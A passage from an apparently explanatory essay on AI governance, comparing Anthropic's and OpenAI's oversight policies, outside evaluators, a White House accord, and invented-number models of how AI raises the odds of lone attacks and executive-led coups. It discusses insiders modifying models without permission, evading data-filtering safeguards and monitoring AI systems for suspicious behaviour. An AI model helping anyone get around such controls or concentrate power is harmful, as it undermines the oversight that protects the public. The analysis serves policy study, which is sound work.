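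This recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following such recommendations on its own. Anthropic itself plans to keep complete records of important AI development work and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems. That could expose an executive's scheme, as long as he cannot alter the records or tell the AI to ignore him.

The chief executive also has a large role in judging the risks. He and the official responsible for the policy give final approval to the company's risk reports, deciding whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with developing or releasing a model. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, hear about the decision afterwards. They must approve a report only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that competitors' AI is dangerous anyway.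 At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate likewise makes the final decisions under the 2025 framework, though the board can reverse them.

Other people at Anthropic have some chance to object. At least 200 employees see each risk report without redactions, and staff can report violations anonymously. The company also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop employees from raising safety concerns publicly. These protections depend on employees who would object, so they will weaken if AI replaces most of the staff.

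Anthropic also promises an outside review when a report covers a model above the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. The Trust must approve the reviewers, who may not have a financial interest in the company or close personal ties to anyone there. They publish their findings, including whether the redactions were reasonable. But they receive the report only after the chief executive has approved it, and they then have 30 days to comment. The company may therefore have acted before the public hears of any objections.

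In September 2026 Anthropic went further and committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator might notice an unexplained training run or an unrestricted copy of a model that does not appear in any report. How much this protects people from the company's leaders depends on whether evaluators can see how executives use the models and whether they can report to someone the executives do not control.

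The Associated Press reported that six technology chiefs signed a White House accord with President Trump later that month. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. An auditor might restrain a chief executive, but the accord offers less protection against a president who wants loyal AI, because Trump said he would choose the person who oversees it.

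The companies' frameworks give little attention to misuse by government customers. Anthropic's recommendations for the automated-research threshold cover users backed by powerful states, but the policy concerns existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems", which might not include a coup in one country. In OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, the heading on external deployment covers protection against both misuse and misalignment, while the one on internal deployment covers testing models' alignment and monitoring their behaviour. Neither heading treats heads of state separately from ordinary customers.

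Davidson and colleagues want developers to train AI to refuse to help with coups and to include the same rule in their contracts with governments. They also propose that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup. But these are only proposals, and a government that wanted a more obedient system could look for another supplier.

### One calculation for two kinds of attacker

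A simple model shows why motive matters when estimating how much AI will increase a risk. The average number of successes per year equals the number of people in a position to try something, times the share who try each year (their propensity), times the chance that an attempt succeeds. All the numbers in the table are invented.

| | People | Propensity | Chance of success | Successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
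| Lone attackers before AI | 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Lone attackers with AI | 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Would-be rulers before AI | 20 | 0.005 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Would-be rulers with AI | 20 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

AI makes each lone attacker ten times as likely to succeed, so successes rise tenfold, from one every ten years to one a year. For would-be rulers, AI raises the chance of success only fivefold, but four times as many of them try because their odds are better, so successes rise twentyfold. An analyst who measured only the AI's capabilities and assumed propensity stayed the same would predict 0.05 successful coups a year instead of 0.2.

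Even with AI, lone attackers in the example succeed five times as often as would-be rulers. Would-be rulers are still the greater danger if a successful coup does more than five times as much harm as a successful attack. The table does not show whether it does, and people who disagree about whether permanent tyranny is worse than a massacre will judge this differently.

Why would propensity respond to the odds? Suppose someone values success at $G$ and would lose $L$ by failing, for example through prison or death. If $s$ is the chance of success, the attempt looks worthwhile when

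$$sG > (1-s)L, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad s > \frac{L}{G+L}$$

At a 10% chance of success, a coup appeals only to people who value power more than nine times as much as they fear the penalty. At 50%, it appeals to anyone who values power more than they fear the penalty. The second group is presumably far larger, and includes comfortable executives who would never have considered a coup that was likely to fail.

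A plotter with better odds of success is also harder to deter. By the same formula, raising his chance of success from 10% to 50% raises the smallest penalty that deters him from one-ninth of what he would gain to the whole gain. A government that already threatens life in prison may be unable to make the penalty nine times as severe.

People who want money respond to the odds in a similar way, though they can still go to prison after a successful crime.

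Someone who does not mind dying has a very small $L$ and may consider even a poor chance worth taking, so better odds will persuade fewer new people to try. They could still persuade some, because a would-be killer may fear humiliation or dislike months of work, and AI could reduce both. Al-Qaeda's leaders apparently became interested in biological weapons after hearing that they were easy to make. If the propensity of lone attackers rose only from 0.001 to 0.002, there would be two successes a year in the example instead of one.

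### Which defences suit which motives

The best defence against people who want money is to make the crime unprofitable. Backups let victims refuse to pay, and banks can stop suspicious transfers. A 2025 report by the cryptocurrency-tracing company Chainalysis, cited by Murray and colleagues, found that ransomware payments had fallen by about 36% in a year and that fewer than half of recorded incidents led to payment. Each refusal makes the next attack less attractive to someone who wants money, but does little to discourage a saboteur who never expected to be paid.

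States respond to threats of retaliation, which is why the attackers in the two electricity models limit the damage they plan to do. But such a threat deters a state only if the victim can identify the attacker. Banerjee and Aarne think the risk of being identified restrains states. They expect that restraint to weaken if small groups can use AI to carry out attacks that only states could carry out before, because a state could then more easily blame someone else.

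Threats are least useful against people who want mass death and expect to die, so planners have to deny them the means. Anthropic's ASL-3 protections include filters on what users ask and what the model answers, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who find weaknesses in the filters, and security against theft of the model. A refusal works whatever the user's motive is. Exemptions are harder to get right because someone must decide which scientists to trust. Bruce Ivins, who the Justice Department concluded had mailed the 2001 anthrax letters, was an Army biodefense researcher with excellent credentials for such an exemption.

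A model's refusals may not stop the people who run an AI company. According to Anthropic's policy, a company's internal tools may be less restricted than its products, and an insider might modify a model without permission. Dividing control is better protection, because then nobody can use those tools or modify a model alone. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that several people approve a model before anyone uses it and that the company check that the model it runs is the one they approved. Davidson and colleagues want security that holds even against senior executives. A state can divide control over its own AI in a similar way by buying from several rival developers.

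Divided control should reduce both the number of coup attempts and their chance of success. Davidson and colleagues suggest that leaders may consider seizing power only if they see a clear opportunity, so making success less likely should also lead to fewer attempts. If divided control returned both numbers in the example to their earlier values, successful coups would fall from 0.2 a year to 0.01. A filter that cut lone attackers' chance of success by the same factor of five, without changing the number of attempts, would reduce their successes only from 1 a year to 0.2.

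### When keeping attackers out strengthens the people inside

Defences against one motive can make another more dangerous. Restricting AI to a few trusted users is a sensible precaution against killers and criminals, but those users will then have capabilities that nobody else can match.

In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model designed to find and exploit security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the model had helped develop working attacks on 948 flaws in Linux, a widely used operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. OpenAI had disclosed 304 critical findings to Linux's maintainers, with proposed fixes. Criminals would want this model, but until the maintainers fix a flaw, anyone with access may know how to break into computers whose owners don't know they are vulnerable.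 OpenAI planned to give all approved customers in this group access within weeks, which would reduce OpenAI's own advantage but not the group's.

The earlier model, again with invented numbers, can show how to weigh the two dangers. The "Broad access" row repeats the results with AI from the table above. The other rows show the results if restrictions change both how many lone attackers can get help and the prospects of would-be rulers.

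| Policy | Successful lone attacks per year | Successful coups per year |
|---|---|---|
| Broad access | 10,000 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 1 | 20 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.2 |
| Access for one small group | 100 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 20 × 0.04 × 0.8 = 0.64 |
| Access for several groups that check one another | 500 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 20 × 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.04 |

Compared with broad access, giving access to one small group prevents 0.99 attacks a year but adds 0.44 coups, so it is better only if a coup does less than 2.25 times as much harm as an attack. Dividing access among several groups leads to fewer attacks and fewer coups than broad access, and is better than one small group unless an attack does at least 15 times as much harm as a coup. This result follows from the assumption that the groups would restrain one another. If they all answered to the same president, the last row would look more like the one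 above it, and a thief could steal the model from more places.

The same conflict occurs inside companies. Banerjee and Aarne recommend separating the teams that remove malicious material from training data, so that no single insider understands the whole system well enough to get around it. They acknowledge that this slows work and concentrates power among the few researchers who know how everything fits together. Monitoring employees has a similar drawback, because records that help a company catch a spy could also help a chief executive identify people likely to oppose him.

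Sharing information can ease the conflict because it doesn't require giving anyone access to the dangerous system. Davidson and colleagues want companies to disclose what their models can do, which rules the models follow and how the companies use their computing power. A legislature could then notice if a company was devoting enormous computing power to an unexplained project.

Some details have to stay secret, and a leader with something to hide can exploit that. Anthropic allows itself to redact its risk reports for reasons that include public safety and commercial confidentiality, and either could be used as an excuse. An outside reviewer who sees the full report can judge whether the redactions are justified but cannot publish the redacted material to prove it, so the public still has to decide whether to trust the reviewer.
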